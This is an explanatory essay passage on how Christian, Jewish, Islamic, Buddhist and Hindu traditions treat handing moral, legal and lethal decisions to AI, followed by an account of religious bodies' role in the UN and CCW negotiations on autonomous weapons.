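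On this account, the officer who rings the baker not only collects a missing fact but also deals with her as a particular person, whereas the software treated her as a case of 18 per cent risk. This argument resembles the Catholic one from mercy, but it does not depend on her having done anything that needs forgiveness. It is also more demanding, because a bank that approved her loan automatically would also have failed to meet her as a person. Few Orthodox bankers would want to apply the argument to approvals. Another difficulty is that, if relationships make someone a person, people who grow attached to a chatbot might seem to be making it one. The Orthodox answer is that personhood begins with God's relation to human beings, which users cannot create.

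A fourth-century Orthodox rule suggests how this could apply to killing. Basil of Caesarea did not class killing in war as murder, but he advised soldiers who had killed to abstain from communion for three years because their hands were not clean. If even a defensive killing calls for repentance, somebody has to be able to repent of it. A machine cannot, and an officer who let it choose the target may not feel he has anything to repent of. No patriarch has applied this reasoning to autonomous weapons, but it would support Leo's rule without relying on just war theory.

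### Why trust sinners to decide?

Christians generally teach that sin has damaged human judgement, and many Protestants give this particular weight. This teaching is a difficulty for anyone who wants humans in charge, because it implies that some judges will jail the wrong defendants and some loan officers will be prejudiced against an applicant's accent. A Protestant therefore has little reason to be surprised that an algorithm did better than New York's judges.

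The evangelical signatories partly accepted this when they asked for AI to correct human bias. But sinners also build the software, choose the threshold and create the records. Southern Baptists wrote in 2023 that the Fall, humanity's original turn away from God, has affected how these tools are developed as well as how they are used. Tripp Parker, a machine-learning leader at Amazon who reviewed the 2019 statement before its release, thought it "anemic" on this subject.

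A fuller treatment would probably favour checks on both humans and software over trusting either to judge. The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr argued in 1944 that people's capacity for justice makes democracy possible and their inclination to injustice makes it necessary. By the same reasoning, a bank should check both its officers and its software for prejudice. The doctrine of sin gives no reason to think humans should decide because they judge better, but it doesn't weaken the argument from accountability, since in Christian teaching God holds sinners responsible precisely when they judge badly.

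Mullally's remark about weakness suggests another reason to keep the decision with a person. An officer who has been ill or missed a payment himself knows that he could be in the baker's position. His limits may make him the right person to hear her, even if they also make his forecast worse.

### How other churches received the encyclical

The World Council of Churches commended *Magnifica Humanitas* to all people. In its *What kind of world are we hoping to build* (2026), Bedford-Strohm stressed that rules had failed to keep pace with the technology and that the public needed protection from the power of data corporations. Mullally cited the encyclical in the House of Lords eleven days after its release. The Archons of the Ecumenical Patriarchate (2026), a group of Patriarch Bartholomew's lay supporters, noted that he had been speaking about AI since December 2024.

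Few other churches responded officially at first. Juicy Ecumenism's *In Rare Shift, Pope’s AI Encyclical Garners Secular Interest, Ecumenical Quiet* (2026) found this surprising in mid-June, because Baptists and Lutherans had already published similar worries about overreliance and lack of transparency. Individual Protestants said more. In Christian Daily's *Read this before being tempted to dismiss the Pope's AI warning* (2026), an evangelical who does not recognise the pope's teaching authority still urged others to listen to the pope. The Washington Stand, a conservative Protestant outlet, linked the encyclical to the Southern Baptist resolution of 2023 and called on Christians to join the coming debates on regulation. Others objected on doctrinal grounds. Vatican Files' *“Magnifica Humanitas”. The Chart of Roman Catholic Humanism and Its Theological Problems* treats the encyclical as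 a programme of Catholic humanism that evangelicals have reason to question, even where they share its fears about AI.

Some Christians want fewer restrictions. Taylor Barkley of the libertarian Charles Koch Institute favours "permissionless innovation", which lets developers proceed without prior approval and deals with problems as they appear. He welcomed the evangelical statement in 2019 because he thought it would calm fears about technology. Parker wanted its drafters to offer a more positive vision of what AI could do. Neither argued that machines should take over moral decisions, and opposing licences for developers is compatible with insisting that a judge read every file.

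The investor Peter Thiel, who describes himself as a Christian, has gone much further. According to press reports of his 2025 lectures in San Francisco, he argued that a modern Antichrist would seek to halt science and gain power by promising safety from dangers such as AI. He fears a world government strong enough to control the technology. The doctrine of sin gives that fear some support, since regulators are sinners too, but the doctrine applies equally to investors and the companies they fund.

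## What do Judaism, Islam, Buddhism and Hinduism say about handing decisions to machines?

Jewish and Muslim jurists mostly begin from obligation. In their view, a machine has no obligations to God, so whoever uses it remains responsible, and it cannot perform acts that require a person bound by God's law. Buddhist teachers look first at the intention behind an act, and Hindu teachers at the duty of the particular person. Official bodies, including those of Conservative and Reform rabbis in the United States and the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, have ruled on parts of the question. Much of the rest is argument by individual scholars or inference from laws written long before computers.

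### An elephant, a monkey and a courtyard

In June 2019 Conservative Judaism's law committee approved Rabbi Daniel Nevins's responsum, *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, by eighteen votes to none. Nevins (2019) asked whether Jews are liable under halakhah (Jewish law) for what machines do on their behalf, and whether autonomous systems may make life-or-death decisions. He also asked whether a robot could perform a religious duty, or count as a person or a Jew.

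He started with the law of agency. The rabbis of the Talmud, a collection of early Jewish legal debate, held that a person's agent is like the person himself. If one man slaughters the Passover lamb for a group, the act counts as done by everyone in it. Because the agent stands in for the sender, he has to be bound by the same law. Israelite farmers had to separate tithes from their crops, and the rabbis ruled that only a fellow "party to the covenant" could do it for them, since non-Jews had no such duty. Later authorities relaxed this rule for some financial matters but not for religious acts.

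An animal can still help. A Jew who wants to walk further than usual on the Sabbath can have food placed in advance at the edge of the permitted distance. He can send the food with an elephant or a monkey, but this has legal effect only if he watches the animal get there and a qualified person is waiting to take the food from it. Nevins inferred that something non-human may carry out the middle of a task if a person who has the duty starts and finishes it. A robot could bring a prayer shawl to a man who cannot leave his bed, but it could not pray for him. Nevins applied the same rule to visiting the sick and comforting mourners.

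This resembles decision support, but Nevins did not use the elephant to settle hospital decisions, and the rule barely addresses how much thought the person at the end must give.

Agency works differently when the agent does wrong. If one man sends another to steal an ox, the thief is liable, because he should have obeyed God rather than the man who sent him. Two Talmudic rabbis explained when this rule applies. Ravina said the agent is liable only if the law binds him too, while Rav Sama said he is liable only if he could have refused. Their test case was a courtyard, which can acquire ownerless property for its owner when the property lands in it. If the property turns out to belong to somebody else, the courtyard's owner is liable, because nobody can blame the courtyard.

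Nevins classed today's machines with the courtyard because they have no obligations and no free will, so liability stays with a person. The Vatican departments reached a similar result when they wrote that only persons can be full moral causes, but Nevins reasoned from rules about theft and tithes and did not need a theory of the soul.

The Talmud's editors thought the two rabbis' tests gave the same result. The tests now seem to give different results for language models, because a chatbot often declines requests, though it is debatable whether this counts as refusing in Rav Sama's sense. The chatbot fails Ravina's test either way, because no commandment binds it. Even a program that turned down every sinful request would have no obligation to do so.

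If the bank's software refuses the baker, the bank is responsible under either test. But a courtyard can acquire things for its owner even while the owner is asleep, so the rule gives the bank no reason to have an officer review her file. When Nevins discussed bias in software, he mentioned home loans and parole and asked for fairness, but he reserved only matters of life and death for humans.

### Who pays for the accident?

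The law of damages complicates this. Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka, two rabbis writing in an Israeli journal in 2018, compared self-driving cars with working animals. They used a distinction from Nahmanides's thirteenth-century discussion of Sabbath work. A ploughman controls his ox with a yoke, so the ox is like a tool in his hand. A donkey driver only urges on an animal that walks of its own accord, and he is less responsible for what it does. Sprung and Malka thought a self-driving car was more like the donkey, and they would excuse its passengers from paying for freak accidents they could not have foreseen.

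The agency rules therefore hold the person fully responsible, while the damages rules reduce his liability the more independently the machine acts, which is an old legal form of the responsibility gap. Nevins saw the danger and cited a warning by the Orthodox rabbi Aharon Lichtenstein (d. 2015) that a brilliant thief could plan a perfect robbery by indirect means and not be liable under the traditional criteria. Nevins wanted liability to rest with the person most responsible for the specific action, and thought the law must have some way to divide it among designers, manufacturers, sellers and users. He did not make this one of his formal rulings.

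His formal ruling on liability is about the Sabbath. Asking a smart machine to do forbidden work on that day is like asking a non-Jew to do it. The rabbis banned such requests, but the ban is of the least severe kind. Illness, human dignity or a religious need can override it. A frail woman may therefore take a self-driving car within the local Sabbath limits.

Yosef Zvi Rimon, an Orthodox rabbi at the Jerusalem College of Technology, discussed liability for self-driving cars in an interview, Jewish Action's *The Next Frontier in Jewish Law* (2020). A driver who steers into a pedestrian has caused the harm himself, as if he were holding a sword. A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian is property that causes damage, like a bull that gores someone. Its owner would have to pay. The owner might object that somebody else programmed the car, but Rimon thought one could answer that the owner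 should have made sure the programmer's work was up to standard. The extent of the owner's liability depends on an older dispute over whether owners are responsible for their property simply because it is theirs or only when they have been negligent.

### A car, a canteen and a weapon

Nevins ruled that only humans have "the right and the responsibility to make life and death decisions", and that they must authorise lethal actions in transport, medicine and war. His rules for self-driving cars illustrate this.

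They draw on a Talmudic story about two travellers in a desert with enough water for only one to survive. Ben Petora taught that they should share it and both die, so that neither has to watch the other's death. Rabbi Akiva taught that the man holding the canteen may drink, because his own life comes first. In another passage, a man tells the sage Rava that the lord of his town has ordered him to kill someone or die himself. Rava tells him to let himself be killed, and asks why he thinks his own blood is redder than the victim's. Rabbi Ephraim Oshry reconciled Akiva's teaching with Rava's in the Kovno ghetto during the Holocaust, when work permits could save only some of the Jews there. He concluded that a person may save himself even if that leaves someone else in greater danger, but may not actively kill.

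From this Nevins worked out instructions for a self-driving car. It should first try to avoid endangering anyone. If it can't, it should sacrifice property before people. If somebody is likely to die whatever it does, it should protect its own occupants, while braking or changing lanes to give the pedestrian the best chance of surviving.

A car with these instructions determines in a fraction of a second who lives. Nevins wanted humans consulted in any life-or-death situation unless the delay would itself endanger life. In a crash it nearly always would, so his ruling permits a good deal of delegation to cars. People make their decision earlier, when they choose the order of priorities, just as the bank's managers choose a threshold.

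Nevins did not extend the exception to weapons, although a commander could also plead that he had no time. His main position was that armies should not use autonomous weapons against people at all. At the least, he thought the laws of war should require specific human permission for each attack on a person, because otherwise commanders could release such weapons without being held responsible for the results. He also noted that Jewish law is cautious about killing, and that a defender who kills an attacker is guilty if less force would have stopped the attacker. Nevins wrote that systems that attack missiles or malware are "one thing", so the missile-defence battery on automatic would be acceptable. The officer approving 180 targets an hour would probably meet the permission requirement too, since Nevins did not say how carefully a human has to consider each attack.

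Nevins says nothing about the difference between the car and the weapon, but it can be defended. The car's makers are trying to prevent deaths and have to plan for the cases where they fail, whereas the weapon's purpose is to kill its target.

Other Jewish writers disagree more sharply. Nevins reported a proposal by the scholar Nadav Berman to ban autonomous weapons based on Genesis 9:6, the verse on bloodshed "by man" that the evangelical Andrew Walker later used. Michael Abraham, an Israeli Orthodox rabbi, takes nearly the opposite view in *And you shall be like God, knowing good and evil*, where he attributes most of the dread of such weapons to a phobia about losing human sovereignty. He accepts regulation but denies that machines are inherently worse than people, and thinks they may sometimes be better. Grossman (2024) left the subject out of his survey, *Jewish Perspectives on Artificial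 Intelligence and Synthetic Biology*, because he had not found much written on it.

### What the golem could not do

According to the Talmud, Rava created a man and sent him to Rabbi Ze'era. Ze'era spoke to the man, got no answer, and told him to return to his dust. Later Jews called such a creature a golem. Around 1700, Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi, whose family believed an ancestor had made one, asked whether a golem could count towards the ten people needed for public prayer.

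He decided that it could not. He reasoned that Ze'era would not have destroyed the creature if it had been of any use for prayer. Ashkenazi also held that destroying it was not murder, because he read Genesis 9:6 as protecting only a human who was formed inside another human. Ashkenazi's son Jacob Emden considered the golem an animal in human shape. He thought that it could not really understand speech and had followed gestures, like a dog trained to fetch.

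Scholars of Jewish law can use the golem as a precedent for something useful that looks human and follows orders but has no place in the community of those who serve God. Nevins relied on this precedent when he ruled that robots may help Jews perform commandments but do not become persons or Jews.

The golem precedent is less secure than it looks, because how it applies to machines depends on why the golem failed. If it failed because it could not speak, chatbots reopen the question, but if it failed because no woman gave birth to it, no machine can pass, however wise. In 2019 Nevins allowed that machines might generate speech, and emphasized their inability to feel responsible, fear failure or love. Nevins (2023), in *Thinking about AI*, admitted that language models had surprised even people who had studied the subject for years.

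The older authorities did not agree about the limits of human creation either, and Grossman sets out four positions. The sixteenth-century mystic Moses Cordovero held that no human could bring a soul down into a golem's body. Tzadok of Lublin gave the golem the status of a non-Jewish human. Gershon Leiner thought that a perfectly righteous person could make a complete human being, and that Rava had fallen slightly short. Ashkenazi's question assumes that the golem might be human, and perhaps even Jewish. A Jew who says that machines can never be moral agents can therefore cite Cordovero, but not the whole tradition. Rabbi Yuval Cherlow, a contemporary Israeli ethicist, nevertheless calls it the accepted faith-based position that people will never create an AI indistinguishable from human intelligence.

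Rimon thinks that even a robot with intellect would lack *da'at*, the understanding that the Torah demands of a Jew who joins the quorum or writes a Torah scroll. But he would let a robot check clothes for the forbidden mixture of wool and linen, since the process is technical and no text requires a human. He would also let a laser warn a ritual slaughterer that his knife is dull, though the slaughterer must make the final check himself. Rimon also imagined a day when AI will make most medical decisions, though he added that doctors have an intuition it lacks. He was describing where research was heading rather than issuing a ruling, but a Vatican official would probably have objected to the prediction.

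In the Jewish year 5784 (2023–24), the responsa committee of the Central Conference of American Rabbis (CCAR), a Reform body, considered the case of a rabbi who had used AI to write. In *Artificial Intelligence and Authorship*, the committee told him that he could acknowledge his own contribution but had no right to hide the program's. The ruling is about honesty and does not cover decisions, but by the same principle, a rabbi who sends someone an answer that software wrote ought to tell them.

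### Accountability, intention and trust in Islam

Muslim jurists use the word *taklif* for a person's accountability under God's law, which applies only to adults of sound mind. In a well-known saying of Muhammad, the pen that records people's deeds is lifted from the sleeper until he wakes, the child until he grows up, and the insane person until he recovers. All three are humans who become accountable once their exemption ends. A machine was never accountable in this sense, so it can't sin or fulfill anyone's duty.

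Another famous saying of Muhammad teaches that actions depend on intentions. Intention, or *niyya*, separates a religious act from a movement that only looks like one, so a man who eats nothing all day because he is too busy has not fasted. It follows that a program can recite a prayer perfectly without praying, and that people who delegate keep their own intentions. A bank manager who automates refusals to avoid facing applicants has acted on that motive, whatever the software does afterwards.

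*Amana* means something held in trust. In the Qur'an (33:72), God offers the trust to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which decline it out of fear, and human beings accept it. Commentators disagree about what the trust is, but many understand it as moral responsibility. In another verse (4:58), God commands people to hand trusts to those entitled to them and to judge with justice. The jurist Ibn Taymiyya based his account of public office on this verse. An official who holds power in trust may use assistants and tools, but he betrays the trust if he passes it to someone unfit to hold it.

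The classical rules for judges apply this idea. Al-Mawardi, an eleventh-century judge from Baghdad, required a judge to be an adult man, sane, free, Muslim, upright, able to see and hear, and learned in the law. Some of these conditions reflect his society, and women now sit as judges in several Muslim countries. A mufti, who issues fatwas, did not have to be male or free, but did have to be sane, upright and learned. A program might pass an examination in law, but it is harder to see what would count as uprightness in a program. Jurists judged uprightness by how a man behaved when he could gain by behaving badly.

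Muslim tradition values a judge's effort as well as a correct judgment. This helps answer the objection that al-Mawardi was choosing between human candidates and never meant to exclude machines. If his conditions exist only to produce correct judgments, accurate software might serve their purpose better than a tired judge. But according to another saying of Muhammad, a judge who makes a sincere effort earns two rewards if he reaches the right answer and one if he gets it wrong. Nobody would make that effort if a program did the work.

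These arguments are inferences from classical law. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy has so far ruled in much more general terms. At a session in Doha on 4–8 May 2025, its council adopted the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The jurists treated AI as permitted by default, on six conditions:

- Its purpose, use, funding and results must be lawful.
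- It must bring benefit and prevent harm.
- It must not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols.
- It must protect information and preserve public and private rights and freedoms.
- It must not threaten individual, social or national security.
- Its use must be honest, transparent and properly documented.

None of these conditions reserves a decision for a human, and the council did not address fatwas or courts. If the baker applied to a bank that followed the resolution, the jurists' first objection would be to the interest on her loan rather than to the software.

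The council also recommended studying whether the law could grant AI legal personality. *Taklif* suggests a limit to what that could do. A state can let a company own property and be sued, but that does not make the company answerable to God, and the people behind it would still be answerable to God themselves.

Before it voted, the council reviewed the Riyadh Charter, a statement of AI ethics from the Saudi data authority (SDAIA) and a body of Muslim states, the Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (ICESCO). The summary of ICESCO and SDAIA's *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026) reports that 53 member countries approved it in March 2025, and that it responds to existing international charters that do not fully reflect Islamic values. The charter has political weight because governments adopted it as policy, but it is not a ruling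 of Islamic law and does not bind believers.

### The monk who digs a pit

Buddhists use the word karma for deliberate action and its consequences for the person who acts. In an early discourse, the Buddha says that by karma he means intention. Someone who treads on an insect in the dark has not killed in the moral sense, while someone who aims at an enemy and misses has still harmed himself through his hatred. A machine without intentions therefore produces no karma, but anyone who builds it, buys it or switches it on does.

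Under the Buddhist monastic code, a monk who digs a pit intending to kill whoever falls in must be expelled if a human being dies there, even if he chose no particular victim and was far away at the time. An officer who releases an autonomous weapon over a district is in much the same position. The code treats killing through another person differently. If a monk sends another to kill one man and he kills someone else by mistake, the offence of killing falls on the one who struck the blow. A human agent can take on the guilt because he has an intention of his own, which a pit lacks. The code applies only to monks and nuns and was not written with autonomous weapons in mind, but the comparison suggests that Buddhists should classify such weapons as traps rather than soldiers.

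This reasoning implies that people remain responsible, but it does not rule out delegation. A doctor who fits an insulin pump out of compassion acts well even though the pump does the dosing. The reasoning also does not show that a human soldier is better than a robot, because Buddhists undertake not to kill at all, and a soldier who kills in anger does himself harm that a robot could spare him.

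Daisaku Ikeda, then president of Soka Gakkai International (SGI), a lay movement that grew out of Japanese Nichiren Buddhism, called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons in his annual peace proposal for 2019. He feared that these weapons would make war easier to start. He also doubted that people who left the killing to a machine could feel the remorse that has led some soldiers to spend their lives working for peace. Hayley Ramsay-Jones, who represented SGI in Geneva, added that systems that recognise white faces more reliably than dark ones would make more mistakes about people with dark skin. Fixing the software would weaken her objection but not Ikeda's. SGI speaks only for its own members, though it joins other religious groups in public declarations on these weapons.

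Buddhists are less committed than Catholics to a particular view of what machines are. They deny that humans have a permanent soul, so they cannot object that a machine lacks one. The Dalai Lama once told a group of scientists that he could not rule out a stream of consciousness entering a computer, if the computer became able to support it. His remark leaves open whether a future machine could have intentions, and therefore karma.

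The philosopher Peter Hershock is more concerned about the users. In *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology* (2021), he argued that people's attention weakens and their old habits grow stronger when systems satisfy their wishes before they have examined them. Buddhist practice consists largely of noticing a desire before acting on it. A person who lets software choose for her based on her past choices gets fewer chances to do that, even if she likes everything it picks.

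### Arjuna has to choose

In Hindu thought, *dharma* covers duty, law and right order, and much of it varies with a person's position and stage of life. The teachings below come from classical texts, and applying them to AI is an inference rather than the position of a modern authority.

In the *Bhagavad Gita*, the warrior Arjuna refuses to fight his own relatives, and the god Krishna tells him that it is better to do one's own duty imperfectly than to do another's well. This goes against the usual argument for delegating to a machine, which is that it would do the job better. A judge whose duty is to judge would not fulfil it by finding a more accurate substitute. People have also used the verse to keep others in the occupation of their caste, and reading it as an argument about responsibility means rejecting that use.

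At the end of his teaching in the *Bhagavad Gita*, Krishna tells Arjuna to reflect on everything he has heard and then do as he wishes. Believers consider this teaching the best advice anyone could get, yet Krishna still leaves the decision to Arjuna. Chatbots that give advice from the *Gita* can fail to tell users to reflect and decide for themselves. In 2023, the news site Rest of World reported that some had told users that killing was acceptable if duty required it. This turns roughly what Krishna advised one warrior before one battle into a general rule.

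Classical Hindu jurists also considered who is responsible for a bad judgment. The *Laws of Manu* assigns a quarter of the guilt for an unjust verdict to each of the wrongdoer, the witness, the members of the court and the king. If a king replaced the members of his court with software, nobody would bear their quarter, but he would still bear his own. A verse attributed to the jurist Brihaspati warns against deciding a case on the letter of the texts alone, because a trial without reasoning destroys *dharma*. Whether a language model could meet this standard depends on whether it reasons in the required sense, which Catholics and functionalists also dispute.

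### One question about fasting

Suppose a man with type 1 diabetes asks a program whether he has to fast for Yom Kippur or Ramadan. The program asks about his insulin, cites the right sources and tells him to eat, as a learned rabbi or mufti would. The objections to relying on it are about different things, so better software could answer some of them but not others.

| Objection | What it concerns | Could a better program answer it? |
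|---|---|---|
| It has no obligations, intention or *da'at* | The machine's nature | No |
| It does not know the man | Its present abilities | Perhaps |
| Only a qualified person may rule | The office of judge or mufti | No |
| He may stop thinking for himself | The person who delegates | No, and it could make things worse |

The objection based on the machine's nature is weakest here, because the man needs to know what the law is and does not need the program to fast, pray or witness anything on his behalf. *Artificial Intelligence can Imitate Rabbinic Rulings*, from the Israeli Orthodox rabbinical organisation Tzohar, distinguishes two meanings of a halakhic ruling, one of which is the general law found in codes such as Maimonides's. A program can report general law without *da'at*, as a printed book can.

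Applying the law to this particular man is harder. Chaim Hillel Raskin, in *AI Paskening Halacha*, holds that a rabbi has to know the sources, the facts and how the law applies to the person asking, including how observant he is. He thinks AI can help gather information but is limited in assessing the questioner. A rabbi who has known the man for years may realise that he plays down his symptoms and will fast unless someone firmly tells him he is forbidden to. This is a good reason to ask a rabbi who knows him, but a rabbi who has never met him and answers by text message has the same limitation as the program. Neither a rabbi nor a program can overrule what the patient knows about his own condition, since the Talmudic rabbis ruled that a sick man who says he needs food on Yom Kippur must have it, even if the doctor disagrees.

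Abraham sees no barrier in principle to a program ruling on Jewish law. According to a summary on his website, he thinks the program only has to analyse the law correctly, as long as people want a correct answer rather than an exercise of binding authority. Someone who also wants guidance and human contact can still go to a rabbi. In a later column, Abraham described the results of an automatic ruling program that his friend Moshe Koppel had trained as quite impressive, and discussed Cherlow's worry that it would rule without sensitivity to the person asking.

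His opponents have to explain why correctness is not enough. Jewish Vues' *Is an AI Posek Kosher?* considers the argument that AI certainly may not issue a ruling if a non-Jew, who can think and reason, may not, but the writer concedes that he knows of no text barring a learned non-Jew. In *Halakhic Ruling by AI*, a reader of Abraham's site tried a better argument, based on the principle that the law "is not in heaven". In the Talmudic story behind the phrase, Rabbi Eliezer disagrees with his colleagues and a heavenly voice declares him right. They follow the majority anyway, because God has given the law to human beings to interpret. If the rabbis could overrule God's opinion, a program's accuracy gives it no authority over them.

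The story is about settling a dispute, however, so it is more relevant to a court than to the diabetic man in his kitchen. Suppose a rabbinical court or an Islamic judge uses the program to decide an inheritance dispute between two brothers. The losing brother has to obey, even if he thinks the program is wrong. Al-Mawardi's conditions matter here, because the loser can ask whether the judge was upright and whether anyone will answer to God for the verdict. In Manu's terms, he can ask who carries the court's quarter of the guilt. Buddhist monks settle disputes in the presence of the community and the people involved, and a verdict from a server would not meet that condition either. All of these traditions could let the program find precedents and draft an opinion. Mohammad Ghotbi, an official in the Iranian seminary city of Qom, told the Financial Times in 2023 that robots could not replace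 senior clerics but might help them issue a fatwa in five hours instead of fifty days.

Using the program can affect the questioner even when its advice is sound and binds nobody. If the diabetic man had been advised to fast and did not want to, he could have changed a detail and asked again until the answer allowed him to eat. If he was proud of fasting, he could have done the same to get approval to fast. People have always been able to look for a lenient scholar, but it used to take longer and the scholar might remember them. Muhammad is reported to have told a man to consult his own heart, whatever rulings people gave him. A questioner who follows that advice can use the program without harm, provided he also enters accurate details about his insulin.

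## Have religious bodies influenced the rules on autonomous weapons?

Religious bodies have pressed governments for more than a decade to keep autonomous weapons under human control. Most governments now support negotiating an international instrument, but no public evidence shows that a religious body changed any government's position. The Red Cross, human rights groups and several smaller states asked for much the same thing, and no one has obtained it yet. In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed only to work on a text for two more years.

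### Three tests of influence

A religious body passes the participation test if it took part, for instance by addressing a meeting or signing a declaration. It passes the wording test if its wording or demand appears in the outcome. It passes the persuasion test only if there is evidence that it changed someone's position.

Suppose twelve residents, including the parish priest, ask a town council for a pedestrian crossing, and the council builds one. The priest got what he asked for, but the council might have built the crossing without him. If a councillor who had opposed the crossing said that the priest changed her mind, that would be evidence of persuasion. The match between his request and the result would also be stronger evidence of his influence if he alone had asked for a handrail and the crossing had one.

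### A party in Geneva, an observer in New York

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty from the early 1980s that restricts land mines and other weapons that governments consider indiscriminate. The Holy See is one of its 128 parties, so it takes part in the talks as a state would. The parties decide by consensus, which gives the Holy See the same formal power to block a decision as Russia or the United States. Because the Holy See wants a new rule, the power to block one is of little use to it.

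At the UN General Assembly in New York, a majority of governments can pass a resolution and no state has a veto. The Holy See is a permanent observer there, so its diplomats can speak but not vote. Of the two forums, it has a full place only in the one where a single opponent can stop a treaty.

### From "proper human control" to a power to refuse

The parties have discussed autonomous weapons since May 2014, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). Campaigners say the Holy See was among the first few states to call for a ban that year. In 2021 it proposed an International Organisation for Artificial Intelligence.

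On 26 August 2024, Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, the Holy See's representative to the UN in Geneva, told the convention's expert group that he wanted a solid and legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. He called for an immediate moratorium on developing and using them until governments had agreed one, Vatican News reported. He complained that battlefields had become testing grounds for new weapons. He also repeated Francis's words to the G7 about protecting a space for proper human control over the choices of AI programs. That phrase is of little use to negotiators because it doesn't specify what the person in control has to be able to do.

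Two other Vatican diplomats raised the subject at other UN bodies. Archbishop Gabriele Caccia told a UN committee that the integration of AI into military systems was part of an arms race that posed an "unprecedented danger to humanity", according to Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat sees use of AI in military systems as ‘unprecedented danger’* (2025). In February 2026 Monsignor Daniel Pacho renewed the call for a moratorium at the Conference on Disarmament, a separate negotiating body in Geneva that has been deadlocked for years. Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons-development* (2026) reported his speech alongside a January memo from the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who wanted the armed forces to build AI and autonomy more fully into their planning. The world's most powerful military was therefore moving away from what the Holy See had asked for.

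The Holy See's most detailed definition of control is in a position paper for the CCW review conference of November 2026. Its diplomats adopted the requirement in Leo XIV's encyclical that control be "effective, self-aware and responsible", and set out conditions, which RIIAL's *Santa Sede* summarises. Whoever authorises an attack must consider the context, the system's limits and the foreseeable consequences. The interface and procedures must give that person a real opportunity to question a recommendation and refuse to use force. The diplomats wrote that nominal supervision is not real control if operations move too fast for this.

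Under that definition, the officer who approves 180 targets in an hour does not control the strikes. The paper also requires that control remain possible when communications deteriorate, which covers the jammed drone. These conditions improve on the 2024 phrase because outsiders can check them. An inspector could watch officers at work and count how often they question a recommendation.

The paper also calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that select people as targets, and on those that can be expected to cause accidental casualties. Read literally, the second part goes further than the law of armed conflict, which allows some unintended harm to civilians if it is not excessive in relation to the military advantage. It could cover a missile-defence battery on automatic, because debris from an intercepted missile might well hurt somebody. Yet the encyclical accepts that AI can improve the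 defence of civilians. The diplomats probably meant weapons whose users cannot predict where the harm will fall, but a treaty would have to specify that.

The Holy See clearly participated. But *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference*, by Payne, dates the Holy See's paper to 19 November, the fourth day of a five-day conference. The paper is very unlikely to have shaped the text that governments had been negotiating since 2024, though the Holy See had made some of the same demands earlier.

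### Peace groups, religious leaders and a bishop

Other religious groups worked mainly through the campaign for a ban. According to campaigners, PAX, a Dutch peace organisation with roots in the Catholic movement Pax Christi, helped found the coalition Stop Killer Robots in 2013, and religious leaders signed a joint declaration against fully autonomous weapons in 2014. Soka Gakkai also campaigned in Geneva and joined Christian groups in the 2021 appeal.

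It is hard to establish whether religious bodies' participation persuaded any government, partly because a coalition's members present their demands together. If a foreign minister accepts those demands after meeting a delegation of Catholics, Buddhists, roboticists and human rights lawyers, outsiders cannot tell whose argument persuaded her unless she says so.

Bishops can influence policy more directly in Britain, where some sit in the House of Lords. The Bishop of Coventry reportedly served on the Lords committee on AI in weapons, which took evidence in 2023. Britain was still arguing for a non-binding agreement rather than a binding treaty at the 2026 conference, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays a Guardian report.

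### What the General Assembly votes show

Supporters of a treaty, frustrated by the consensus rule, also turned to the General Assembly. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on a draft resolution in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes on it in December. The table gives votes in favour, votes against and abstentions.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
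| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | – |

The resolutions ban nothing and do not bind governments. Austria put forward the 2024 text with 27 co-sponsors. It led to talks in New York that were open to all states for the first time, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. Stop Killer Robots reported that in 2025 governments asked the parties in Geneva to finish the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations. In October 2026, 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument.

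No later committee vote has matched the 164 yes votes of 2023, which came before both Francis's speech to the G7 in June 2024 and Leo's encyclical in May 2026. If papal teaching had won over governments, one might expect support to have grown after either. The committee added seven votes between 2025 and 2026, but differences in attendance can produce a change of that size. In 2024 support rose from 161 in committee to 166 in the General Assembly within a month because five more states, including Botswana and Grenada, voted yes, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. In 2025 it rose by eight between the committee and General Assembly votes. The resolutions also differ from year to year, so a government that stopped voting yes may have objected to a new paragraph.

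These totals don't rule out persuasion, because governments that already voted yes may have started to work harder for a treaty. The list of governments willing to negotiate from the expert group's draft is a better place to look for it. Brazil spoke for 42 of them in September 2025, and a year later there were more than 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Leo released his encyclical during that year, so it could have contributed to the growth. But diplomats were also improving the draft, and the review conference deadline was approaching, and either could explain the growth on its own.

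The resolutions share some language with religious texts. Governments warned in 2025 that autonomous weapons could lower the threshold for conflict, and Pacho gave the same warning a few months later. Ikeda had made a similar point for Soka Gakkai in 2019, and secular campaigners used it too, so the phrase cannot be traced to any one of them. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), which the full Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025, recognises the contributions of UN bodies, the Red Cross, civil society, academia and industry. It does not mention religious bodies separately, although peace groups such as Pax Christi would count as civil society.

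### Geneva, November 2026

The CCW parties had a text to work from when they met for their Seventh Review Conference on 16 November 2026. Their expert group had adopted its final report in early September, as Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. Leo XIV complained in his 30 October appeal to the parties that too little was being done to regulate AI, according to El Diario de Sonora's *El papa León XIV insta a prohibir las armas autónomas letales* (2026).

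Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations to agree a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which also relays the Guardian's report. The proposal failed just before 5 a.m. on 21 November, after an all-night session.

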